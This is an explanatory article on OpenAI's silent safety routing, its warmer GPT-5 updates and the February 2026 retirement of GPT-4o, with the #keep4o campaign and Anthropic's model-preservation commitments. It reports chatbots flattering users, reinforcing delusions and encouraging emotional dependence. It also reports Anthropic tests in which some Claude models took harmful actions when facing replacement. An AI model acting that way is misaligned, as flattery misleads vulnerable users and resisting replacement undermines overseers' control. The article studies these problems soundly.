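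## Autumn 2025: rerouted conversations and a warmer GPT-5

Paying users could select GPT-4o from August 2025 until OpenAI retired it the following February. During those months, OpenAI began routing some of their more emotional messages to other models and made GPT-5 friendlier for people who found it cold. The company was worried about losing ground to competitors.

### Safety routing

OpenAI first described the plan to redirect messages in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued. The company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its only example was a conversation showing signs of "acute distress". OpenAI said its tests had found that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently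 and were harder to manipulate.

On 27 September users discovered that the redirection had started. The technical data that accompanies ChatGPT's replies showed that an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety was answering some of their messages. Turley confirmed in a post, quoted in Willison (2025), that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system".

ChatGPT routed each message separately. GPT-5 or a reasoning model answered the messages the system classified as sensitive, and the model the user had picked answered the rest. ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked, so someone talking to GPT-4o about a divorce could get answers from two models without knowing it.

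Turley wrote that the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, the pseudonymous user Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges with a chatbot that the tester had named Nexus to find out how broad the coverage was. GPT-5 answered when the tester asked for a summary of the last reply, but the safety model answered when the tester wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" and made the same request. The safety model also answered a message that was only affectionate.

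This evidence is weak because it comes from one tester and one affectionate persona, and the two requests for a summary came at different points in the chat, so earlier messages may have influenced the result. The analysis also concerns GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o. But The Decoder reported that other users had similar results, including switches when they asked the chatbot about its own awareness.

Messages that show real distress are so rare that needless switches between models, like needless hotline referrals, are hard to avoid. Estimates OpenAI published in October imply that at most 90 messages in 100,000 showed signs of suicidal thinking, heightened attachment to ChatGPT, or psychosis or mania. A system that caught all 90 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would reroute about 11 harmless messages for every one it rerouted correctly.

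### What paying users lost

Paying users objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another. One, quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, a TechCrunch report, found that many experts and users welcomed the new protections, while others accused the company of treating adults like children. Lex argued that supplying a different product from the one selected could be a deceptive trade practice under consumer law, for example in Australia. No court had ruled on that argument.

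Turley replied that the routing resembled the way ChatGPT already passed hard questions to reasoning models, and that the goal was always to give answers in line with the Model Spec. That is a reason to reroute a message, but not to do it without telling the user. In August, OpenAI had responded to complaints about GPT-5's faulty autoswitcher by showing which model had answered. It could have done the same here without letting people opt out.

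The word "silent" is only partly fair, since OpenAI had announced a narrower version of the plan more than three weeks earlier. People who used GPT-4o to edit marketing copy would rarely have noticed the routing, but those who used it as a confidant would have lost it in the conversations that mattered most to them. For them, OpenAI had partly reversed its decision to bring the model back.

The routing did, however, provide the safeguard that had been missing when OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August. The company could keep selling the model while preventing it from answering the messages that worried the company most.

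### Where the messages went

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the quick version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. It also began sending sensitive messages from chats with other non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead of to a reasoning model. OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant now handled such messages as well as a reasoning model and answered faster.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gives more uneven results. It reports how often each model avoided disallowed content in conversations chosen for their difficulty. On delusions, psychosis and mania, the October version of GPT-5 Instant succeeded 94 percent of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 47 percent. On emotional reliance, they scored 99 and 81 percent. GPT-5 Thinking did better on two self-harm tests, scoring 96 and 98 percent against GPT-5 Instant's 89 and 94.

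OpenAI's original argument for reasoning models held for self-harm, but in September the company may have been sending people with delusions to a model that failed OpenAI's own test more than half the time. The test is deliberately hard, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely gpt-5-chat-safety resembled GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI also gave no score for GPT-4o, so the figures do not show how much the switch helped those users.

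OpenAI still listed rerouting among its safety measures on 27 October, and in November it said it could route to "specific safer models" if a new model did badly. Its release notes, which run to August 2026, do not record an end to the routing. OpenAI later added "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. It explained that without such context a later conversation might look harmless. Routing on individual messages also lacks this context.

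### Relaxing the restrictions

OpenAI said its warmer GPT-5 of 15 August was no more sycophantic than GPT-5's earlier personality, the only version it used for comparison, according to the announcement reproduced in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. It called added phrases such as "Great start" genuine touches and "not flattery", which would be true only if the model used them when the praise was deserved.

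Altman announced a larger change on 14 October. He wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as saying that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He said ChatGPT would have more personality and that verified adults would be able to get erotica from December. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that this could help OpenAI sell subscriptions.

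TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will soon allow erotica for adult users* objected that the company had provided "little to no evidence" that it had mitigated the problems. The objection was fair at the time. Thirteen days later, OpenAI published its clinicians' ratings, which showed a real improvement, though the new model still gave 48 to 61 percent as many undesired replies as GPT-4o, depending on the kind of conversation. OpenAI could accurately have said that it had reduced the problems.

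The erotica proved harder to deliver than the post implied. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the December safety document for the next model, reported that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text. OpenAI treated this as a fault and added safeguards in ChatGPT to counter it.

### Code Orange

In the same month as Altman's post, Turley told all OpenAI staff that the company was in a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

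This is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's managers saw a commercial cost in the safer model, but it does not show that people were leaving. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million in the spring to 700 million in August and 800 million by the autumn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figures for cancelled subscriptions or for daily use before and after August.

Weekly users can increase while daily users fall. For example, if half of 700 million weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day, it has 350 million daily users. If the weekly total then rises to 800 million but only 43 percent open it on a given day, it has 344 million. Turley may have seen such a fall, or growth that was slower than he wanted. The reported parts of the memo do not show which.

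The revenue figures that Wu cites are from May 2024, long before the flattering updates of 2025. The analytics company Appfigures estimated that ChatGPT's net revenue from mobile apps rose 22 percent on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and that the month's total of $20.3 million was a record at the time. This shows that a popular launch can raise revenue, but GPT-4o was then new in many ways.

Rivals seemed to be gaining, and by December Google's Gemini had improved enough for Altman to declare his "code red". But people might have moved to Gemini for better answers, lower prices or its place in Google's other products, and none of the reporting separates these reasons from dislike of GPT-5's manner. Turley's diagnosis could be right, but he ran the product under pressure, and a complaint about tone is easier to act on than competition from a better model.

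A target for daily users also favours warmth that brings people back the next day. It does not directly reward long sessions, because someone who asks one question a day counts the same as someone who talks to ChatGPT for six hours. Return visits had also helped HH win its test in April. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the *Times* that the company watches whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". As in April, the measure did not separate users who returned because ChatGPT was useful from those who returned because they depended on it.

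### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, described the new quick model as "warmer by default". OpenAI must have begun work on the model before October, so the Code Orange cannot have been the reason for it. This time the company let paying users keep selecting GPT-5 for three months so they could compare the two.

OpenAI also expanded the personality settings from the four that launched with GPT-5 (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd) to eight styles, including Friendly (formerly Listener) and Candid. Some users could also adjust how warm or concise ChatGPT was and how many emoji it used. Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said that "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI reboots ChatGPT experience with GPT-5.1 after mixed reviews of GPT-5*.

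Of these changes, personality settings best fit OpenAI's own rules, because a user who picks Friendly has asked for friendliness. The risk is that the model also becomes more agreeable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested this by giving personas to 13 small open models. Agreeable personas shifted the models towards validating the user's opinions, though the effect varied widely between models, and in some a persona reduced sycophancy. ChatGPT runs on much larger models. OpenAI said in August that its first four personalities met its standard on sycophancy, but it published no such result for the new ones.

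The data on the warmer default are better. The table shows how often each version of the quick model avoided disallowed content in OpenAI's set of difficult conversations.

| Version | Delusions, psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, 12 November | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, 11 December | 99.5% | 93.8% |

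GPT-5.1 did worse than the version it replaced on both tests. Its failure rate rose from 1.4 to 5.5 percent on emotional reliance and roughly doubled on delusions. OpenAI called both regressions "slight", and they are small compared with the gain since August. Early measurements on real conversations also suggested that GPT-5.1 did worse on emotional reliance but slightly better on delusions, though OpenAI had little confidence in either result.

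GPT-5.2 more than reversed the earlier decline on delusions, but it scored slightly below GPT-5.1 on emotional reliance. This suggests that a model can improve on one problem without improving on the other. A friendly model can learn to tell a frightened user that no aircraft is stealing their thoughts. It is harder to make a chatbot that people enjoy confiding in and that also discourages them from relying on it.

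On 27 October, two weeks before GPT-5.1, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section has "root" authority, so nobody can override it in a conversation, whereas users had been able to switch off the rule against sycophancy. The next default model then did worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI measured and disclosed the problem, which it had not done for HH, and promised to investigate. But it did not delay the release over a moderate decline, although it had said after the April failure that behaviour problems could block a launch.

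OpenAI kept adjusting its models' style in both directions. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and in February it made the model "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it cut back on caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback. Two weeks later it reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies, which may have led users to send fewer messages.

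### Did the warmer models flatter more?

OpenAI published a sycophancy score for GPT-5 in August, but its safety documents for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 contain none, so outsiders cannot tell from the company's figures whether the warmer models flattered people more than the first GPT-5 did.

Mowshowitz thought that GPT-5.1 flattered users. In *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* ("glazing" is slang for flattery), he reviewed the sample replies that OpenAI had chosen to advertise the model. In one example, a user who had spilled coffee before a meeting asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 replied that most people hardly notice such things. GPT-5.1 Thinking's reply included the same reassurance, but added that small mishaps make people more likable and that colleagues probably respected the user for powering through. It had no basis for the claim about the colleagues.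 However, GPT-5's reply also contained some unearned praise, and a handful of examples can't show how often either model flatters users.

Mowshowitz reports that #Keep4o campaigners, whom OpenAI was trying to win back, complained of therapy-speak and excessive filtering in GPT-5.1 and said that no preset could replace GPT-4o. OpenAI posted 59 replies in a Reddit question-and-answer session that drew about 1,100 comments, many of them hostile to its safety rules. Mowshowitz suspected that most users were content with those rules and that the company was hearing from a vocal minority.

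Later studies provide broader measurements, though none compares the warmer models directly with the GPT-5 of August:

- Conlon and Schwardmann measured the sycophancy of many companies' models by release date and found only a small upward trend since 2024, which could be due to chance. About 65 percent of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.
- Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them, and had newer models write the next reply. Some harmful behaviour had become rarer, but newer models were not consistently better. With GPT-5.4, more of the earlier conversation led to more delusional replies.

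The second study is less favourable to the new models than it looks. All of them behaved better than the chatbots in the original transcripts, but GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, also did better when the researchers ran it again. The researchers had picked the conversations because they went badly, so almost any second attempt would look better.

By September 2026, developers still could not easily remove flattery without losing warmth. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 that call for some validation. With ordinary instructions, the models failed 26 to 64 percent of the sycophancy scenarios. An instruction to put accuracy first lowered that rate in every model but also made every model colder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from failing about one of the 110 validation scenarios to failing 28, and GPT-6 Astra went from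 about one to 17. Across the eight models, about half of the new failures were severe.

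## February 2026: the final retirement and the campaign that continued

OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 to calm a protest, then spent the autumn making GPT-5 warmer. On 29 January 2026, it said these improvements were in place and that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It would also remove three other older models that day, along with the original GPT-5, whose removal it had already announced.

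GPT-4o was the only retired model that OpenAI thought needed "special context". The company said it had brought the model back because some Plus and Pro subscribers preferred its warmth and needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. Users could now adjust warmth and enthusiasm in GPT-5.2, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

### A removal with notice

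In August 2025, people lost GPT-4o as soon as their accounts received GPT-5. This time they had 15 days' notice, an explanation, and a replacement that had been available for weeks. OpenAI staff discussed how to word the news respectfully because they expected some users to be upset, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima.

According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans kept GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular purpose. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change. OpenAI described their models as similar to GPT-4o but separate from the text model it was retiring.

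Users protested again despite the notice. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt, told the *Journal* that getting rid of it was "evil". Other users thought removing it the day before Valentine's Day was a cruel joke on people who had romantic relationships with it. A petition to bring the model back had almost 21,000 signatures just after the removal, according to TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'*.

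Three days before the removal, #keep4o campaigners set out their demands in the *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026). They wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT, a public release of its weights, and a signed apology for broken promises, the secret routing of messages to other models, and mockery by staff. They said they would cancel their subscriptions together if OpenAI did not agree by the end of 12 February.

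They supported their case with their own survey of 604 people. Among respondents who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, for example because of a disability, 47 percent said their therapists viewed this use positively and none reported a negative view. People who loved the model were probably the most likely to respond, so the survey cannot show how GPT-4o affected disabled users in general, though it is evidence that some valued it highly. The campaigners also cited Lai's study of the August protest as proof of a neurological form of bereavement, but Lai had read posts on X and measured nothing neurological.

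OpenAI went ahead with the retirement on 13 February. Two weeks later, more than 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October, and OpenAI had not responded to the campaign.

Lai found that people may protest because a company takes away their choice, which suggests that a gentler removal should cause less anger. The February 2026 retirement partly tested that idea, but with a different group of users. Anyone still choosing GPT-4o in January had rejected the alternatives after having months to try them, so even a considerate removal was likely to upset them.

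### Who the 0.1 percent were

Journalists soon converted OpenAI's 0.1 percent into a number of people. AI News' *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, applied it to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 800,000. Keegan, in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*, used the same two figures and concluded that this was still a lot of people.

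The 800,000 is an inference, because OpenAI's 0.1 percent describes people who chose GPT-4o each day, while the 800 million is a weekly total. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of its daily users, the number would be smaller. It would be 400,000, for example, if half of the weekly users opened ChatGPT on a typical day. Nobody outside the company can check this, since OpenAI does not publish a daily count (TechnologyChecker, *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026*, 2026). However, some people didn't use GPT-4o every day, so more people used it in a week than on any one day.

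The percentage is also calculated from a base that includes people who could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only paying customers had that option. The best available figures for paying customers come from OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published two weeks after the retirement. ChatGPT then had more than 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. The table shows what the 0.1 percent could mean under three assumptions.

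| What the 0.1% is a share of | People choosing GPT-4o each day | Share of 50 million consumer subscribers | Share of all 59 million paying users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million weekly users | 900,000 | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| 800 million weekly users | 800,000 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 400 million daily users (assumed) | 400,000 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Between about 0.7 and 1.8 percent of paying users therefore chose GPT-4o on a given day, roughly 7 to 18 times the share OpenAI announced. The true share may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI was gaining subscribers quickly in January and February and so had fewer when it made the announcement. The 50 million may also include subscribers on cheaper plans, and the *Journal* reported that GPT-4o was available only to people paying at least $20 a month.

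The campaigners called the 0.1 percent "statistical gaslighting". They were right that OpenAI had chosen a flattering base for its percentage, but GPT-4o was a minority choice on any of these assumptions. That seems at odds with Surge AI's blind comparison, in which raters split almost evenly between GPT-4o and the first GPT-5. One reason for the difference is that most people accept a default. Subscribers had to find GPT-4o in a submenu for every new chat, and by January the alternative was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had designed partly to please them. The daily figure is probably a fair measure of how many people felt strongly enough about GPT-4o to keep selecting it, but not of how many would have preferred its answers.

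In OpenAI's own practice, a small group of users could still matter. The company had brought in clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies to people with signs of psychosis or mania, who by its own estimate were an even smaller group than GPT-4o's users. But GPT-4o's small share of users helps explain why the campaign failed. If 800,000 people had all cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $16 million a month. That same February, it announced $110 billion in new investment and said that January and February were on track to be its best months ever for new subscribers. That claim leaves out cancellations, so it does not show how many people joined the strike, but the strike did not stop ChatGPT from growing.

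### The reason OpenAI left out

OpenAI's announcement did not mention harm. But the *Journal*, citing people briefed on the decision, reported that officials said in internal meetings they were dropping GPT-4o partly because the company had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

Altman had already said something similar during OpenAI's livestream of 28 October 2025. He took questions in order of popularity, and so many were about GPT-4o that he skipped some. "There are some real problems with 4o," he said, adding that people in fragile psychiatric situations could get worse when they used such a model. He said most adults could use it safely, but that OpenAI had to protect minors and adults who were not in a state of mind to choose what they really wanted.

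Roon, the OpenAI researcher, called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November and added that he hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the second remark but not the first, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. He argued that training on human feedback had made the model especially prone to flattery, mirroring people's emotions and reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was a symptom of this. He was speaking for himself, and the campaigners saw him as hostile. According to their press release, when he was warned in February about provoking them, he replied "Just love kicking the hornets nest so much", and another employee advertised a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach. Neither remark is evidence about the model's safety, but both made it harder for users to believe that OpenAI was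 removing it out of concern for them.

The evidence that safety was a motive is much stronger for February than for August, but still incomplete. If harm had been the only reason, OpenAI would probably not have given 15 days' notice or kept older versions available to developers for almost another year. The company also retired models that nobody had linked to delusions. Most likely, the harm gave OpenAI a reason to want GPT-4o gone, and the small number of users made it feasible to remove.

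Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, said OpenAI should have acted sooner, and plaintiffs' lawyers thought their suits had forced the decision to retire GPT-4o. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the *Journal* that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 15 months, so it would have accounted for most of the cases in any such collection even if it had been no worse than its rivals.

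### What Altman had promised

OpenAI's leaders had made several statements about how long GPT-4o would stay and how much warning users would get.

| Date | Statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2025 | Altman: OpenAI will "watch usage to determine how long to support it" | OpenAI gave low usage as its reason |
| 12 August 2025 | Altman: "plenty of notice" before any removal | 15 days |
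| August 2025 | Turley: users would get a heads-up, "just like we do in the API" | Developers using the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o got 91 days |
| 28 October 2025 | Altman: "no plans to sunset 4o", but no promise to keep it forever | OpenAI announced its retirement 93 days later |
| 28 October 2025 | Altman: "Yes", adults would get legacy models without the routing | OpenAI retired the models |

Turley did not specify how much notice "plenty" meant, but he compared it with the API in an interview with The Verge, reposted as *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. The API policy promises developers at least three months' notice, even for specialised chat models. After the August backlash, Platformer had argued that users deserve at least several months, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. The fifteen days' notice was far shorter than either.

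The October statements are harder to judge. Altman said that OpenAI would not promise to keep GPT-4o "till the heat death of the universe", and "no plans" may have been true that day. He was less guarded when he answered "Yes" to a question that, as the campaigners quote it, was whether adults would get legacy models back without rerouting. That answer gave subscribers good reason to expect to keep the model. Three weeks later, OpenAI told developers that it would remove the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had announced no schedule for removing it from ChatGPT.

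The campaigners accused OpenAI of deliberate deception, saying Altman's "Yes" kept people subscribed through the holidays while the company was already planning the removal. They had no evidence of when OpenAI made the decision. The known facts support a weaker charge, that OpenAI broke its promise of plenty of notice and let people rely on an assurance that lasted three months.

The campaigners were also suspicious because 13 February was the deadline US senator Elizabeth Warren had set for OpenAI to answer questions about its finances. A simpler explanation for the date is that the first GPT-5 was due to be retired that day, three months after the launch of GPT-5.1. That schedule probably also explains why the date was unfortunately close to Valentine's Day.

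### The end of GPT-4o in the API

Developers lost GPT-4o in stages. The table gives the dates from OpenAI's retirement schedule, with the removal from ChatGPT for comparison.

| Version | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| May 2024 snapshot | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
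| August and November 2024 snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 92 days |

When OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, Willison predicted "a small but determined rush" to other chat services that used the API. Once chatgpt-4o-latest was gone, those services could no longer offer the 2025 versions. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the chat version of GPT-5.1, which it shut down in July 2026.

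OpenAI gave the last two snapshots about half the notice that its policy sets for generally available models and did not explain why, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted. If OpenAI was relying on the policy's safety exception, it has not told the affected developers.

OpenAI's current schedule gives 14 January as the shutdown date, and the shutdown was still planned as of 4 December, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026). The suggested replacement is GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper but reasons before it answers by default, so old software may become slower or stop working properly. A few speech and transcription models with "4o" in their names will remain available until late January or February. OpenAI also tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying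 for dedicated computing capacity. A company with enough money could therefore keep using GPT-4o, but an individual who wants to talk to it could not.

### The demand for the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and powerful enough computers can run it without the developer's help. As OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from one service after another, campaigners increasingly asked for its weights instead of access to it.

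A petition on 2 February 2026 asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights under a licence for non-commercial research. By October it had collected only 472 signatures, about 2 percent of the number on the petition to keep the model in ChatGPT. Apparently most supporters wanted to go on talking to GPT-4o in the usual way, and few were interested in a file they could not run at home. In July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version under a licence that would let anyone use and modify it. The coalition wrote that OpenAI should at least promise not to delete the model if it was not ready to decide.

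The latest proposal came on 7 October from a long-standing campaigner who posts as BlueBeba. Under the proposed archiving policy, OpenAI would release a model's weights once it stopped developing the model, but would keep the training data, training methods and internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe.

Campaigners argue that if GPT-4o is too outdated for OpenAI to offer, it cannot also be too valuable to share, and that releasing it would use none of the company's computing power. Release would also prevent anyone from taking the model away from users again. Researchers could rerun the exact version that users praised and families blame, which is now impossible outside OpenAI. *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, argued that a system that had shaped how millions of people think about AI is part of the historical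 record. The developer asked for a published policy on what happens to weights, and for a review period in which researchers and civil society could comment before a retirement.

OpenAI has not answered the proposal, but its past statements and actions suggest a case against it. Its safeguards for GPT-4o in late 2025 depended on running the model itself. OpenAI could send a distressed user's message to another model, treat teenagers differently from adults, and change the system prompt overnight. It could do none of this with a copy running on someone else's computer. If officials found the model's harms hard to contain even with these tools, a company offering it as a companion app would be less likely to contain them, and might not try. Developers can also retrain a released model to remove its safety training, and OpenAI could not recall it.

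The July coalition replied that OpenAI's August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o had rated the model low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. These ratings don't cover the reported harm, which came from flattery and emotional dependence. OpenAI also wrote the document seven months before it released GG, the version the coalition wants. Altman had criticised GG as too sycophantic.

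A better argument for release is that other companies already offer plenty of flattering models, as Cheng and colleagues found, so one more might add little harm. Much depends on whether the danger comes from flattery in general or from people's bonds with GPT-4o in particular. If it comes from the bonds, release would return the model to the people most attached to it, with no one watching for signs of trouble. It would also return it to people like Estrella, who believe it kept them alive.

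Keeping the weights is a much easier request to meet. OpenAI could promise not to delete GPT-4o without exposing anyone to it, and could still let approved researchers study it or release it in 10 years. Altman seemed open to something like this in the October livestream, when someone asked about the original GPT-4. He thought OpenAI might release old models "as museum artifacts someday", though he doubted that GPT-4 would be very useful in practice.

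### Retirement at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on preservation. In November 2025, it acknowledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that retiring a model has costs even when its replacement is better. It promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly or used heavily internally for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but that much remained to be done to give people access to old models.

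Anthropic's reasons only partly overlap with those of the GPT-4o campaigners. The company mentioned users who value particular models, but also its own safety tests, in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. A model that expects to be preserved may have less reason to resist replacement. In GPT-4o's case, the resistance Roon described came from people.

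Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, retirement is necessary for now because keeping old models publicly available is costly and complex. The company made an exception for Opus 3 and kept it available to all paying users, partly because of user demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. It also gave the model a weekly newsletter.

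Anthropic will not treat most of its models this way, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to retire in January 2027. Anthropic's policy would meet the July coalition's minimum request for GPT-4o, but not the demand to use the model or release it, because Anthropic keeps the weights private. OpenAI's retirement schedule sets notice periods and suggests replacements but contains no commitment to preserve weights.

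OpenAI now replaces its chat models more quickly than it did in GPT-4o's time. GPT-5.1 lasted four months in ChatGPT, and OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 on the day it announced the end of the last GPT-4o snapshots. In November 2026 the company set a date for retiring GPT-5.6, and some users complained that GPT-6.2 was worse, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). One called the change "painful".
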